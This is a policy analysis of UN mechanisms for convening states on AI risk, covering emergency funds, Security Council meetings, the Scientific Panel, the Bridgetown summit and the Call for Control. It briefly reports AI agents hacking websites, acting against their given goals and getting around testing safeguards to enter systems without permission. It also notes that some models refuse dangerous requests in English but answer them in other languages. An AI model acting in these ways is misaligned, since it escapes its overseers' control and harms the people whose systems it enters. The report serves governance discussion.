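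New appeals are also harder to fund. Aletihad (2026) reports that official development assistance, the aid governments give to poorer countries, fell by a record 23.1 per cent in 2025.

### Money arranged in advance

Prearranged funds avoid the wait for a pledging conference. They differ mainly in what they can pay for and how the money is withdrawn.

| Fund | Years | What it pays for | What releases the money |
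|---|---|---|---|
| Central Emergency Response Fund | Since 2006 | Urgent humanitarian aid through UN agencies | A decision by the UN's emergency relief coordinator |
| WHO Contingency Fund for Emergencies | Since 2015 | The first weeks of a health response | A decision within WHO |
| Pandemic Fund | Since 2022 | Mainly laboratories, disease surveillance and health workers | A governing board's decision on applications |
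| Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility | 2017 to 2020 | Outbreak response in the poorest countries | An insurance formula, or a committee's decision for a smaller cash reserve |

The Central Emergency Response Fund released $15 million for COVID-19 on 1 March 2020, two months before the European Commission's conference. WHO's contingency fund can be even faster, as it was for Ebola in May 2026. In both cases, an official could release the money without negotiating with donors or waiting for a number to pass a threshold.

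The amounts are small because both funds depend on voluntary contributions. In 2016 the Assembly endorsed an annual target of $1 billion for the Central Emergency Response Fund, but by the end of 2025 the fund had never reached it. WHO aimed to keep $100 million in its own fund. Such sums can pay for the first teams and supplies, but an epidemic that lasts for months needs other funding.

The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, pays countries to prepare for pandemics, so its applications and reviews can take months. It can move faster when its board wants it to. In September 2024, about five weeks after WHO declared an emergency over mpox, the fund approved around $129 million for ten African countries.

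### The pandemic insurance that paid late

The World Bank designed the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility after the West African epidemic, to get money to poor countries before an outbreak became a disaster. The bank claimed that such a facility could have provided $100 million as early as July 2014, months before aid on that scale arrived.

Most of the money was insurance. In 2017 the bank sold $320 million of bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through similar contracts. Investors received high interest but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. Japan and Germany paid most of the premiums, which came to roughly $100 million over three years.

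For Ebola, the conditions were:

- at least 12 weeks had passed since the start of the outbreak
- at least 250 people had died
- at least 20 of the deaths were in a second country
- the number of cases was still growing

An outbreak that met all the conditions would trigger a payment of $45 million, rising to $90 million after 750 deaths and $150 million after 2,500.

The Ebola epidemic that began in eastern Congo in August 2018 killed 2,287 people, nine times the minimum for an insurance payout. The insurance paid nothing, because it also required deaths in a second country, and the handful in Uganda were too few. The facility gave Congo about $61 million from its separate cash reserve, which a committee could award at its own discretion.

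The rule about a second country made some sense to investors, who were insuring against a pandemic, not every serious local epidemic. But whether a virus has crossed a border is a poor measure of how far it has spread. Congo is more than five times the size of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone combined, so a virus could travel much further there than it had in West Africa without leaving the country. The rule also penalised success, because stopping the virus at the Ugandan border prevented the payment.

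COVID-19 was slow to meet the conditions for coronaviruses. The 12 weeks ended in late March 2020. Cases also had to be growing fast enough in poorer countries, many of which had few tests and so reported few cases. On 17 April the firm that did the calculations confirmed that the outbreak qualified. This was 108 days after WHO learned of the cases in Wuhan and 78 days after it declared an emergency. By then there were about two million confirmed cases worldwide.

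The insurance then paid $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus. The facility divided it among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. The payout exceeded the premiums the donors had paid, but it came too late to help contain the virus, and the World Bank dropped its plans for a second round of bonds that year.

The facility's trigger was exact because investors needed one that neither the bank nor a government could manipulate. Deaths are fairly hard to fake and an outside firm can count them, but they are among the last signs of an epidemic to appear. A laboratory result or a cluster of sick nurses comes much earlier but is more often a false alarm, so investors would have charged more for a trigger based on either. A policy with the same 12-week wait could not have paid out for the 2026 Ebola outbreak until August, whatever happened in May.

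A fund that belongs to donors can tolerate a false alarm because it loses only what it has spent, so it seems sensible to let an official release a small amount on early evidence and to keep exact conditions for larger payments. If a fund for AI incidents paid only after attacks had caused a set amount of damage, auditors could check the condition, but the money would arrive too late to prevent that damage.

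### The proposed AI fund

The largest sum under discussion for AI at the UN would help poorer countries use and develop the technology, and is unrelated to emergencies. An advisory body that Guterres had appointed recommended a global fund for this purpose in September 2024. That month, member states asked him only for "innovative voluntary financing options" in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, which tracks this request, marks it as completed because he submitted a report.

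That report, from July 2025, suggests an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion. It sorts countries into five levels of AI capacity, from "nascent" to "developers". The fund would start mainly with countries at the lowest level, which typically have weak internet connections, little computing power and few trained people. Over two to four years, it would help a group of them acquire basic computing, data and skills. In 2024, 59 per cent of member states and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

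Governments and charitable foundations would provide most of the money, and all of it would be voluntary. The report also suggests that large technology platforms could donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, the platforms would need $6 trillion of transactions to raise $3 billion. The report cites a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for Unitaid, a global health agency, since 2006. But in France and other countries that charge is a tax that airlines must collect, whereas a technology company could stop donating whenever its profits fell.

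After submitting the report, Guterres said in a speech published by the United Nations that he would soon consult governments and possible funders about setting up the fund. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he set a target of $3 billion, the top of the range, and called it less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to the UN's text. This is true only of companies with revenue above $300 billion, such as Amazon and Apple. He also told the summit that AI's future must not depend on "the whims of a few billionaires" (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits*, 2026), but a voluntary fund of this size might well need some of their money.

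The Assembly had not adopted his target. In July 2026 its president at the time, Annalena Baerbock, said the fund was part of UN80, a wider UN reform programme, and would carry over to the session that began in September. She thought it was too early to discuss figures, according to Donmez (2026).

On 23 November, Guterres still described the fund as something he had proposed, according to the Emirati state news agency WAM (2026). That day's Bridgetown declaration named no donors, so the fund had a target and a purpose but no known money. Guterres had about five weeks left in office to raise some.

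Governments have been more willing to contribute institutions than money. More than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported training and research network, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund to bridge technology*. By the Bridgetown summit, the network had 27 centres in five regions, WAM reports. A government can nominate an institute it already runs without asking its parliament for new money.

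### Building capacity and responding to an incident

The proposed fund would build capacity, meaning the computers, data and skilled people that a country needs to use AI and judge its risks. Some of this capacity would also help with incident response, because a country needs trained people to find out what an AI system has done, stop it and restore the services it has damaged. High-income countries have 500 teams for responding to cyber incidents and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, cited before the summit (Global Issues reported his remarks). The fund could help create more of these teams.

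But a grant that takes years to produce results cannot help a country whose power grid failed yesterday. The country would need specialists within hours and perhaps generators for its hospitals. The Central Emergency Response Fund could pay for some of the humanitarian aid, though probably not for finding out how an AI agent got into the grid. WHO's contingency fund could help only with the effects on health. The affected government would have to pay for the rest itself or appeal to donors, as the UN did over Ebola.

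Barbados could also try to make the developer pay. At Bridgetown, Mottley said an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, Berliner Zeitung reports. This would put the cost on the company that created the risk, but Barbados would have to prove whose agent was responsible and then win a claim against a foreign company, which could take years.

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds pay victims of tanker spills when the shipowner's insurance is not enough. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea must finance the funds. A comparable fund for AI could first pay a bank or hospital harmed in an AI incident, then seek repayment from the developer. It would need a treaty or matching national laws to make companies contribute, and governments would have to agree on these before an incident.

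## How has the UN convened on AI so far?

The General Assembly has never held a special or emergency session on AI. States have instead discussed it at meetings that needed no emergency procedure: ordinary Security Council meetings, a new yearly conference that began in Geneva, and the Bridgetown summit.

### Four Security Council meetings

Britain called the Council's first meeting on AI for 18 July 2023, less than eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, chaired it. The briefers were Guterres, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Clark argued that governments could not leave the development of AI to companies alone and needed ways to test the systems themselves. Zeng suggested that the Council consider a working group on AI, but the meeting ended without a resolution or agreed statement.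 Guterres told members about an advisory body he was setting up. In September 2024 that body recommended an international scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments, and the Assembly later created both.

The United States called the second meeting for 19 December 2024, during its presidency of the Council. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, chaired it, and Guterres spoke again, alongside the AI scientists Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University. President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea chaired the third on 24 September 2025, an open debate in which states without a seat on the Council could also speak. The briefers were Guterres, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who has long warned about loss of control of AI, and Yejin Choi of Stanford. Neither meeting produced an agreed text.

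France convened the fourth meeting on 23 September 2026, and its foreign minister chaired it. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The earlier meetings covered a wider range of subjects, including disinformation, weapons and the use of AI in peacekeeping.

The United States and China took opposite positions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). With the two so far apart, an agreed text was unlikely, and the meeting seems to have ended without one. Around the same time, but outside the UN, the two governments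 made a narrow deal with each other on AI incidents.

### What a month in the chair allows

A Council president can hold a meeting on AI without an emergency or a new agenda item. The Council's standing item "Maintenance of international peace and security" is broad enough to cover almost any subject. The president proposes a meeting under it, circulates a short paper on the theme and suggests briefers. Members seldom contest the agenda of a themed meeting, partly because each wants the same freedom during its own month as president.

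This is the easiest way to get AI before the Council, but it depends heavily on who holds the presidency. Seventeen months passed between the British meeting and the American one. In 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo held the presidency in July, when the Hugging Face attack became public, and Denmark held it in August. The Council did not meet on frontier AI until September, under France.

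Ministers at a themed meeting also have to do little more than read prepared speeches, and the Council president normally does not put a text to a vote. A president who wanted a decision would have to negotiate a draft with the other 14 members beforehand, and a permanent member could still veto it.

### The Scientific Panel

On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, after negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica. The resolution created the UN's two standing bodies on AI, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Both deal only with non-military AI.

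The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ο ΟΗΕ διορίζει σαράντα διεθνείς επιστήμονες για την AI* (2026). No more than two can share a nationality. Guterres chose them from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by his technology office and two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, according to AP (2026). Most are AI specialists, but they also include Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Two members are American and two are Chinese.

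The Assembly still had to appoint the panel's members. The United States, which considered the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, asked for a recorded vote. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to a Russian member. The vote came 170 days after the Assembly created the panel, even though no country had voted against creating it.

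The panel's main duty is to publish an annual report that brings together existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can explain a danger to governments but should not tell them which policy to adopt.

A yearly report would be little use in an emergency, but the panel also publishes short thematic briefs. One brief, on AI agents, described the Hugging Face attack and came out as the Assembly opened in September, about two months after the attack became public. Another, on how countries can build the capacity to test AI, appeared on 22 November, the day before the Bridgetown summit, according to ABC Color's *Guterres advierte del aumento en "riesgos" de la IA* (2026).

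Two months is quick for an international scientific body but slow compared with a WHO outbreak notice. The panel could probably write faster if it had to. Getting information is harder, because the panel cannot compel an AI company to hand over logs or test results. After an incident, it has to rely on what the company and outside investigators choose to publish.

### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting at which governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups compare their approaches to AI. Estonia and El Salvador co-chaired the first one. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's technology office jointly run its secretariat. The UN's *Setting the Scene* records that their heads joined Guterres and the Assembly's president for the opening ceremony. The co-chairs write a summary of the discussion, and the participants do not negotiate a declaration.

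The resolution schedules the Dialogue alongside larger UN meetings, which makes it cheaper to attend. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, around the time of the ITU's yearly AI summit. The second is due at UN headquarters in New York in May 2027.

Guterres later said that 111 of the countries that attended in Geneva were new to discussions on AI. He was probably referring to the summits and agreements that a smaller group of mostly rich countries had organised outside the UN, since the whole General Assembly had already adopted resolutions on AI. In 2024 his advisory body found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. For many governments, the Dialogue may therefore be the only regular meeting on AI that they can take part in.

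Neither the Dialogue nor the Scientific Panel can call an urgent meeting of states. The Dialogue meets on dates set long in advance, and its co-chairs cannot add a session after an incident. The panel's co-chairs can brief the Assembly up to twice a year. If the panel concluded that a new model was dangerous, it could publish a brief the same week, but a government or the Secretary-General would have to take the matter to the Security Council or the Assembly.

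This division of work was visible in September 2026, when the panel published its brief on the Hugging Face attack and France called the Council meeting. The brief gave ministers a common description of what had happened, which was useful because most of them have no experts of their own to ask. But France did not need the panel's permission to call the meeting, which the panel could not have called on its own.

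### Why Barbados hosted a summit

Guterres and Mottley convened the one-day Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, explained its origin to Mark Leon Goldberg, host of the podcast Global Dispatches. He said concern had been rising about incidents in which AI models hacked into websites and acted against the goals people had given them. Political interest had also grown, and by his count AI came up in nearly three times as many speeches to the Assembly as a year earlier.

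Barbados does not build frontier AI, which Gill presented as a reason to meet there. He said the countries most exposed to a global problem should help shape the response instead of adapting to decisions made elsewhere. Mottley had become well known for making much the same argument about climate change. A summit in Barbados could also bring in governments that had seen AI safety as a concern for the United States, China and a few European countries.

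Gill also wanted to widen the definition of the problem. He accepted that frontier models pose important risks, but said risks arise wherever someone deploys AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions. On this view, a hospital that buys an unreliable diagnostic system has an AI safety problem even if the system is several years old. This wider definition is reasonable and gives every country a reason to attend, but it leaves less time for the incidents that prompted the summit.

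Nationnews' *Barbados to host international AI safety summit* (2026) announced the date on 31 October, 23 days before the meeting. That is more notice than the Assembly's rules require for a special session, but little for a summit that has to attract ministers and company executives.

### Who came and what they discussed

The UN's advance estimates of attendance at the summit varied. A UN preview put the number at about 150, including some people online, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Berliner Zeitung cites other advance information from the UN that put it above 250.

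The preview listed members of the Scientific Panel and Chinese experts among the expected participants, along with the ministers, executives and American diplomat. WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the panel held its second meeting in Barbados at the same time. Macron argued in a video message that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call before they can sell in a market. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also spoke by video and said that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" but needed to spread more quickly in poorer countries.

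Two roundtables followed the opening speeches. The first covered risk management, including testing models, preparing for incidents and learning from past ones. The second, called "AI for Humanity", covered access to AI and how it handles different languages and cultures. Noura Al Kaabi, a minister from the United Arab Emirates, presented her country's Arabic-language models there.

The second roundtable also touched on safety. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the Scientific Panel, said that models perform worse and may be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in another language, and a company that tests mainly in English could miss the fault. Much of the discussion, however, reflected developing countries' worry that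 they will be left without the benefits of AI. A summit on frontier AI alone would have been more focused, but fewer of those countries would have had a reason to come.

### Military AI stays off the agenda

The organisers excluded military AI from the discussions and had practical reasons to do so. Governments already hold separate talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. Shortly before the summit, those governments extended the talks to 2028. The exclusion also matched the non-military scope of the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue, and probably made it easier for the major military powers to send representatives.

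Guterres nevertheless repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons and warned that the capacity to weaponize AI was concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies, the news agency dpa-AFX reported.

Civilian and military AI are hard to separate in an emergency. An agent that can break into a company's servers can also break into an army's, and investigators may need weeks to find out whether a criminal, a government or the agent itself was responsible. A forum that discusses only civilian incidents would have to decide whether an attack belonged on its agenda before anyone knew who was responsible.

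### The call for a risk management framework

Guterres and Mottley issued the summit's closing call to action in their own names. Guterres told reporters that the hosts wanted member states "to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework".

His own speech went further, asking states to develop the framework "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Governments can agree to begin discussions while conceding almost nothing, but finishing a framework in a year would require concessions. The summit did not bind any government to try to meet that deadline.

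Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* gives the six parts of the framework as Guterres described them:

- safety measures that countries would hold in common
- similar methods for testing AI systems
- explicit standards and protections
- a minimum level of transparency
- checks on the most advanced models by independent evaluators and overseers
- help for each country in applying the other five

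Gill had described some of the details to Goldberg before the summit. Governments would use the same terms for the same risks and run tests whose results they could compare. They would share information about serious incidents and near misses, and might use insurance to cover any remaining risks. Each country could still choose its own rules, as long as its safeguards were compatible with other countries' safeguards.

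The fifth part of the list is the most difficult because an independent evaluator needs access to a company's models. The company could grant access voluntarily, or its home government could require it. For most frontier models, this means persuading American or Chinese companies or their governments. In an article that Berliner Zeitung cites, Gill and Renata Dwan pointed out that the United States and China had not backed earlier major initiatives on AI safety.

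None of the six parts would require states to meet after an incident. The framework could still make an urgent meeting easier to call, because a government that wanted one could cite a shared definition of a serious incident and test results that other governments accepted. At present, that government would have to explain the danger from the beginning, probably with evidence from a company that another government did not trust.

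Gill called Bridgetown a starting point and named three meetings in 2027 at which governments could continue the work: the second Global Dialogue in May, an AI summit in Switzerland in June, and the G20 summit of major economies, which Britain will host in Manchester in December. A one-year deadline would fall in late November 2027, just before the G20 summit. Guterres's successor takes office in January 2027 and will have to decide whether to keep to that timetable.

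### From the Hugging Face attack to the meetings

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026. The Security Council met on frontier AI 69 days later, and the Bridgetown summit opened 130 days after the disclosure.

Part of this response depended on the calendar. The Assembly's yearly gathering of leaders was already due in September, and France, which held the Council's rotating presidency that month, chose the subject of the Council's meeting. France may have planned to discuss AI anyway, since it had hosted a large international summit on the technology in February 2025, but the summer's incidents gave the meeting a more specific theme. Bridgetown was more clearly a response to the incidents, because it was not on the regular UN calendar and Gill attributed it directly to them. The Dialogues of July 2026 and May 2027 were already in the plan the Assembly approved in 2025.

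The 69 days fall between the Council's times for Ebola and COVID-19, on which it adopted resolutions 41 and 153 days after WHO's declarations. This comparison makes the response on AI look better than it was, because the Council held only a briefing in September 2026. However, no organisation had declared an AI emergency in July, so governments had no official signal to act on.

Any member of the Council could have obtained a meeting in July, so procedure does not explain the wait. Governments may have wanted to know more about the attack first, or they may have seen it as a matter for the companies and the police. Many were also preparing for September, when their ministers would be in New York anyway.

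### A divided vote in the General Assembly

On 24 November, the day after the Bridgetown summit, the General Assembly's Second Committee approved a Russian draft resolution on the UN's AI bodies by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The committee handles economic and financial questions and includes every member state. The resolution's title refers to supporting the work of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the resolution, and Brazil, China and India voted in favour.

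The draft has 13 paragraphs. It affirms the UN's central role in global discussions of AI and calls for human rights to be protected throughout an AI system's life. According to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report from Russian state media, the draft also opposes letting a small group of countries and companies monopolise AI, calls for wider access for developing countries and excludes military uses. As the Russian outlets describe it, the draft would give neither body the power to call a meeting.

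Western countries opposed the text. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, said they had resisted its passages on technology sharing and development, and accused them of using pretexts to delay important decisions. This is the main sponsor's account, and some governments may have voted against the draft mainly because Russia had written it.

The result was still much closer than earlier decisions on the same institutions. The Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue by consensus in August 2025, and only two countries voted against the panel's members in February 2026. Many of the 57 opponents in November had supported the panel both times, so they had not necessarily turned against it. Their votes suggest that a resolution on AI can quickly lose broad support once it addresses who owns the technology and who must share it. Talks on a risk framework would have to deal with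 both questions. The full Assembly was due to vote on the Russian draft in December.

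## What has been proposed for convening states on AI?

Since 2024 a group of futurists and scientists has asked for a special session of the General Assembly on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Such a session could in principle open within weeks, but it would happen only once. In September 2026 Finland and Norway suggested an institution that would convene states whenever AI systems reached certain levels of ability. This would allow repeated meetings, but governments would have to set up the institution first.

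### The letter of September 2024

The Millennium Project, an international network of researchers who study the future, made the first of these requests on 9 September 2024. With two similar organisations, it sent an open letter to Philémon Yang of Cameroon, the Assembly's incoming president. The 230 signatories were politicians, business leaders and academics working on AI or futures research, according to the *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024).

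They feared that companies and governments could release many unregulated versions of AGI on the internet within the decade. A system able to rewrite its own code might keep improving until nobody could understand or control it. To prevent this, they wanted governments to license such systems and the UN to coordinate the licensing. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said that building AGI before solving this problem would be "a fatal mistake for human civilization".

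The signatories wanted the special session to pass a resolution setting up a "committee of the willing", made up of volunteer states, to draft a UN convention on AI. The convention would have one section on narrow AI, which does specific tasks, and another on AGI, and could later lead to a specialised UN agency.

Willing states can draft a treaty without the Assembly's permission. Canada and other governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside the UN's disarmament talks. But a mandate from the Assembly would have helped by giving poorer countries a say in the committee's task before drafting began.

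### The former presidents' report

The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, an association of former Assembly presidents, took the next step at its 2024 gathering in Seoul, where it decided to appoint a panel of experts on AGI. The council is not a UN body and cannot call a meeting of states. *Governance of the transition to AGI*, published on the technology blog dw2 (2025), quotes the panel's mandate and much of its report.

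Earlier international work had dealt mostly with narrower systems, so the former presidents wanted the panel to concentrate on AGI, which they said did not yet exist. Jerome Glenn, the head of the Millennium Project, chaired the panel. The other eight members included Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Lan Xue of China and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor who helped create Skype. The panel presented its report to the council in Bratislava in April 2025, and the council published it the next month.

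The panel's case for urgency rested on timing. Many forms of AGI could appear before 2030, it argued, and national and international institutions take years to set up, so governments that wait for proof will start too late. Meanwhile, countries and companies were racing each other and putting speed ahead of security. The panel listed six consequences of doing nothing:

- a loss of human control that nobody could reverse
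- help for states or terrorists in making weapons of mass destruction
- large cyberattacks on power grids, banks and hospitals
- a concentration of wealth and power that could destabilise countries
- threats to humanity's survival
- the loss of the benefits that well-managed AGI could bring

The panel recommended that a General Assembly session on AGI consider four measures. A Global AGI Observatory would track research and send early warnings to governments. An international system would certify AGI as secure and trustworthy. A framework convention would sort systems by level of risk and set "red lines or tripwires" for development. The UN would study whether to create an AGI agency, possibly modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

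The observatory and the tripwires come close to a permanent warning system for governments. But in the recommendations dw2 quotes, the panel did not say who would have to meet after a warning, or how soon.

The report is also weaker independent support for a special session than it first appears, because Glenn helped organise the 2024 letter before leading the panel. Bengio and Russell add scientific authority on the dangers of AGI, but their expertise is less relevant to whether a special session is the best remedy.

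### The Club of Rome's letter

On 16 March 2026 the Club of Rome, an international group best known for its 1972 study *The Limits to Growth*, published another request, titled *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly*. The letter went to Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, and to Guterres, his technology envoy and the co-chairs of the Scientific Panel. Its 43 signatories include Glenn and the British economist Kate Raworth.

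Most of the signatories work on sustainability or futures research, so they relied on AI specialists for evidence of danger. They quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. They also pointed out that large technology companies expected to invest $650 billion in AGI.

Their new argument was that the Scientific Panel would be too slow. They expected it to need several months to organise itself and a year to produce its first results, by which time AI would have advanced by several generations. They asked for an AGI working group within the panel. They also wanted Baerbock's office to send the 2025 report to every member state and arrange a briefing on it, leading to a special session.

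The panel published its brief on AI agents in September, seven months after the Assembly appointed its members, so the signatories were too pessimistic about its speed. They had more reason to worry about its priorities. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a slide presentation given to the former presidents in May, quotes Bengio, by then a co-chair of the Scientific Panel, as regretting that the panel had no AGI working group. One of its groups did cover misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. But Bengio said his colleagues were much more worried about current harms, inequality and the concentration of power, and that some resisted discussing loss of control because they found it hypothetical.

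This is one side of an argument between scientists, and his colleagues may have thought the evidence too thin. It also dates from before the attack on Hugging Face, which may have changed some minds. Still, a government that wanted the UN to examine AGI in particular had no obvious place to raise it.

The campaign has also had trouble defining the session's subject. The former presidents asked for work on a technology that did not exist. In March 2026, the Club of Rome's signatories claimed that early forms of AGI had already appeared. Two months later, Glenn's presentation divided AGI into early, middle and later stages, and said only systems in the middle stage could rewrite their own code. The Charter would allow a special session on an undefined subject, but a convention would have to state which systems it covered.

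### From a letter to 97 governments

An expert letter has no procedural force, and nobody who received these letters could have convened a special session alone. In 2024 the signatories asked Yang to convene one, which the Assembly's president has no power to do. The 2026 request for a briefing was more realistic, because a president can organise one without a vote. An ambassador who attended might then persuade a government to formally request a special session.

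One government would have to write to the Secretary-General, and 97 of the 193 members would have to support the session within 30 days. In May 2026, 20 months after the first letter, Glenn's presentation still listed a request from member states among several ideas "for discussion".

By 20 November 2026, 32 states had signed Finland and Norway's Call for Control. The European Commission also signed, but it has no vote. A special session would need the support of 97 governments, so even if all 32 states wanted one, they would have to find 65 more. They have not asked for one, and signing a general appeal does not show that a government would support a special session.

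An ordinary Assembly resolution could be easier to win than a poll of the members, because not answering a poll has the same effect as refusing. The Russian draft on AI passed in committee in November 2026 with the support of 79 states, but that would be 18 short of the 97 needed in a poll.

Either count looks achievable, partly because agreeing to attend a meeting commits a government to very little. In February 2026, 117 countries approved the members of the Scientific Panel despite American opposition, and in 2020 a majority agreed to the COVID-19 session within the 30 days.

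The focus on AGI would be a bigger obstacle than the number of states needed. Many of the 65 states still needed would have to come from Africa, Asia and Latin America, where governments often care more about access to AI than about AGI. Sponsors could add access to the agenda, as the hosts of the Bridgetown summit did, but that would invite the dispute over sharing technology that divided the committee in November.

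A special session may not be needed, since the Assembly could create an observatory, commission a study of a new agency or start treaty negotiations by ordinary resolution, as it did to create the Scientific Panel. A special session would mainly add attention. That was a good reason to hold one in 2025, when Glenn's panel concluded that leaders urgently needed to know more about AGI, but it is a weaker reason after a General Debate in which most speakers mentioned AI.

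Setting a date for a session can still force states to decide, as it did with the 2001 session on AIDS. A session on AI would probably work best with a similarly specific aim, such as creating a system for reporting serious incidents. A complete convention on AGI would be too much for states to settle in a few days, even after long preparation.

### Why an emergency session would be harder to justify

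The Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026) calls for an "emergency" session in its headline but, like the letter, for a special session in its text. An emergency session would require both a deadlocked Security Council and at least an apparent threat to peace.

The deadlock would be awkward to arrange, because a resolution on AI would have to receive at least nine votes and then be vetoed. With fewer than nine votes, the draft would fail without a veto, and the Council would not be deadlocked in the sense the procedure requires.

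States calling for an emergency session on AGI would have to argue that it was already a threat to peace, while experts disagreed about whether it existed. A specific attack would give them a much stronger case. If a government traced the failure of its power grid to an AI agent operating from another country, and a permanent member vetoed the Security Council's response, many states might accept that as grounds for an emergency session. But the debate would be about the attack and who was responsible for it.

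The AGI campaign also hardly needs the emergency procedure's speed. Saving days matters in a war, but a convention would take months or years to draft, whether delegates first met within 24 hours or within six weeks.

### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is one page long and refers to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and entered real computer systems without permission.

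The signatories ask companies to adopt open safety protocols and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want the protocols to include "mandatory" testing before a model's release, though testing is mandatory only if a government requires it. The signatories also ask governments to agree on common standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region gain expertise.

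The last request, the one about convening, is for UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore" creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

This institution could bring states together before anyone was hurt, whereas Guterres's Emergency Platform would have been activated only after a global shock. It would address his complaint to reporters in Bridgetown that governments too often "are playing catch-up", as allAfrica reports. But a government can agree to "explore" an institution without promising to create it, join it or pay for it.

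At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. Eleven of the countries were European, including Iceland and Moldova. The others included Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but none was in Latin America or the Caribbean. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

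The initiative grew over the next two months. A day after the launch, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. On 28 October, leaders from 31 countries attended an online meeting held by Støre and Stubb, according to Calea Europeană's *Inteligența Artificială a devenit o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* (2026). That figure counts attendance, not signatures. Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* reports that experts from interested states were to discuss possible international mechanisms next. At Bridgetown, according to Xinhua, Mottley said participants had urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. She was presumably referring to this one.

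The October meeting suggests that these governments could convene one another without a new institution. They could agree to hold a video call whenever a model passed a certain test. The two countries that produce most frontier models would still be absent, and a new institution would have the same problem unless they joined.

Critics have attacked the Call as weak and slow. Morten Goodwin, a Norwegian professor, said it had no real power (Eriksen, 2026, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*). He is right about the text, which is not binding, but the same is true of nearly every document at this stage of a negotiation.

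Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while AI companies carried on. In his view, the European Union and the United States could act sooner by enforcing existing laws, including those against hacking, and by threatening executives with prison and their companies with fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

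Governments could both enforce the law and set up an institution with members from every region. Enforcement would probably change companies' behaviour faster, but European or American prosecutors would act mainly after someone had broken a law, and they would have no duty to warn Kenya about a test result. The institution could give that warning.

### What the Call leaves open

The Call contains no thresholds and no procedure for a meeting. Before an institution could convene anyone, governments would have to settle at least five questions:

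- Which abilities count, and at what level?
- Who runs the tests?
- Who declares that a model has crossed a threshold?
- Which states and companies must attend?
- What can the meeting decide, and what happens to the model in the meantime?

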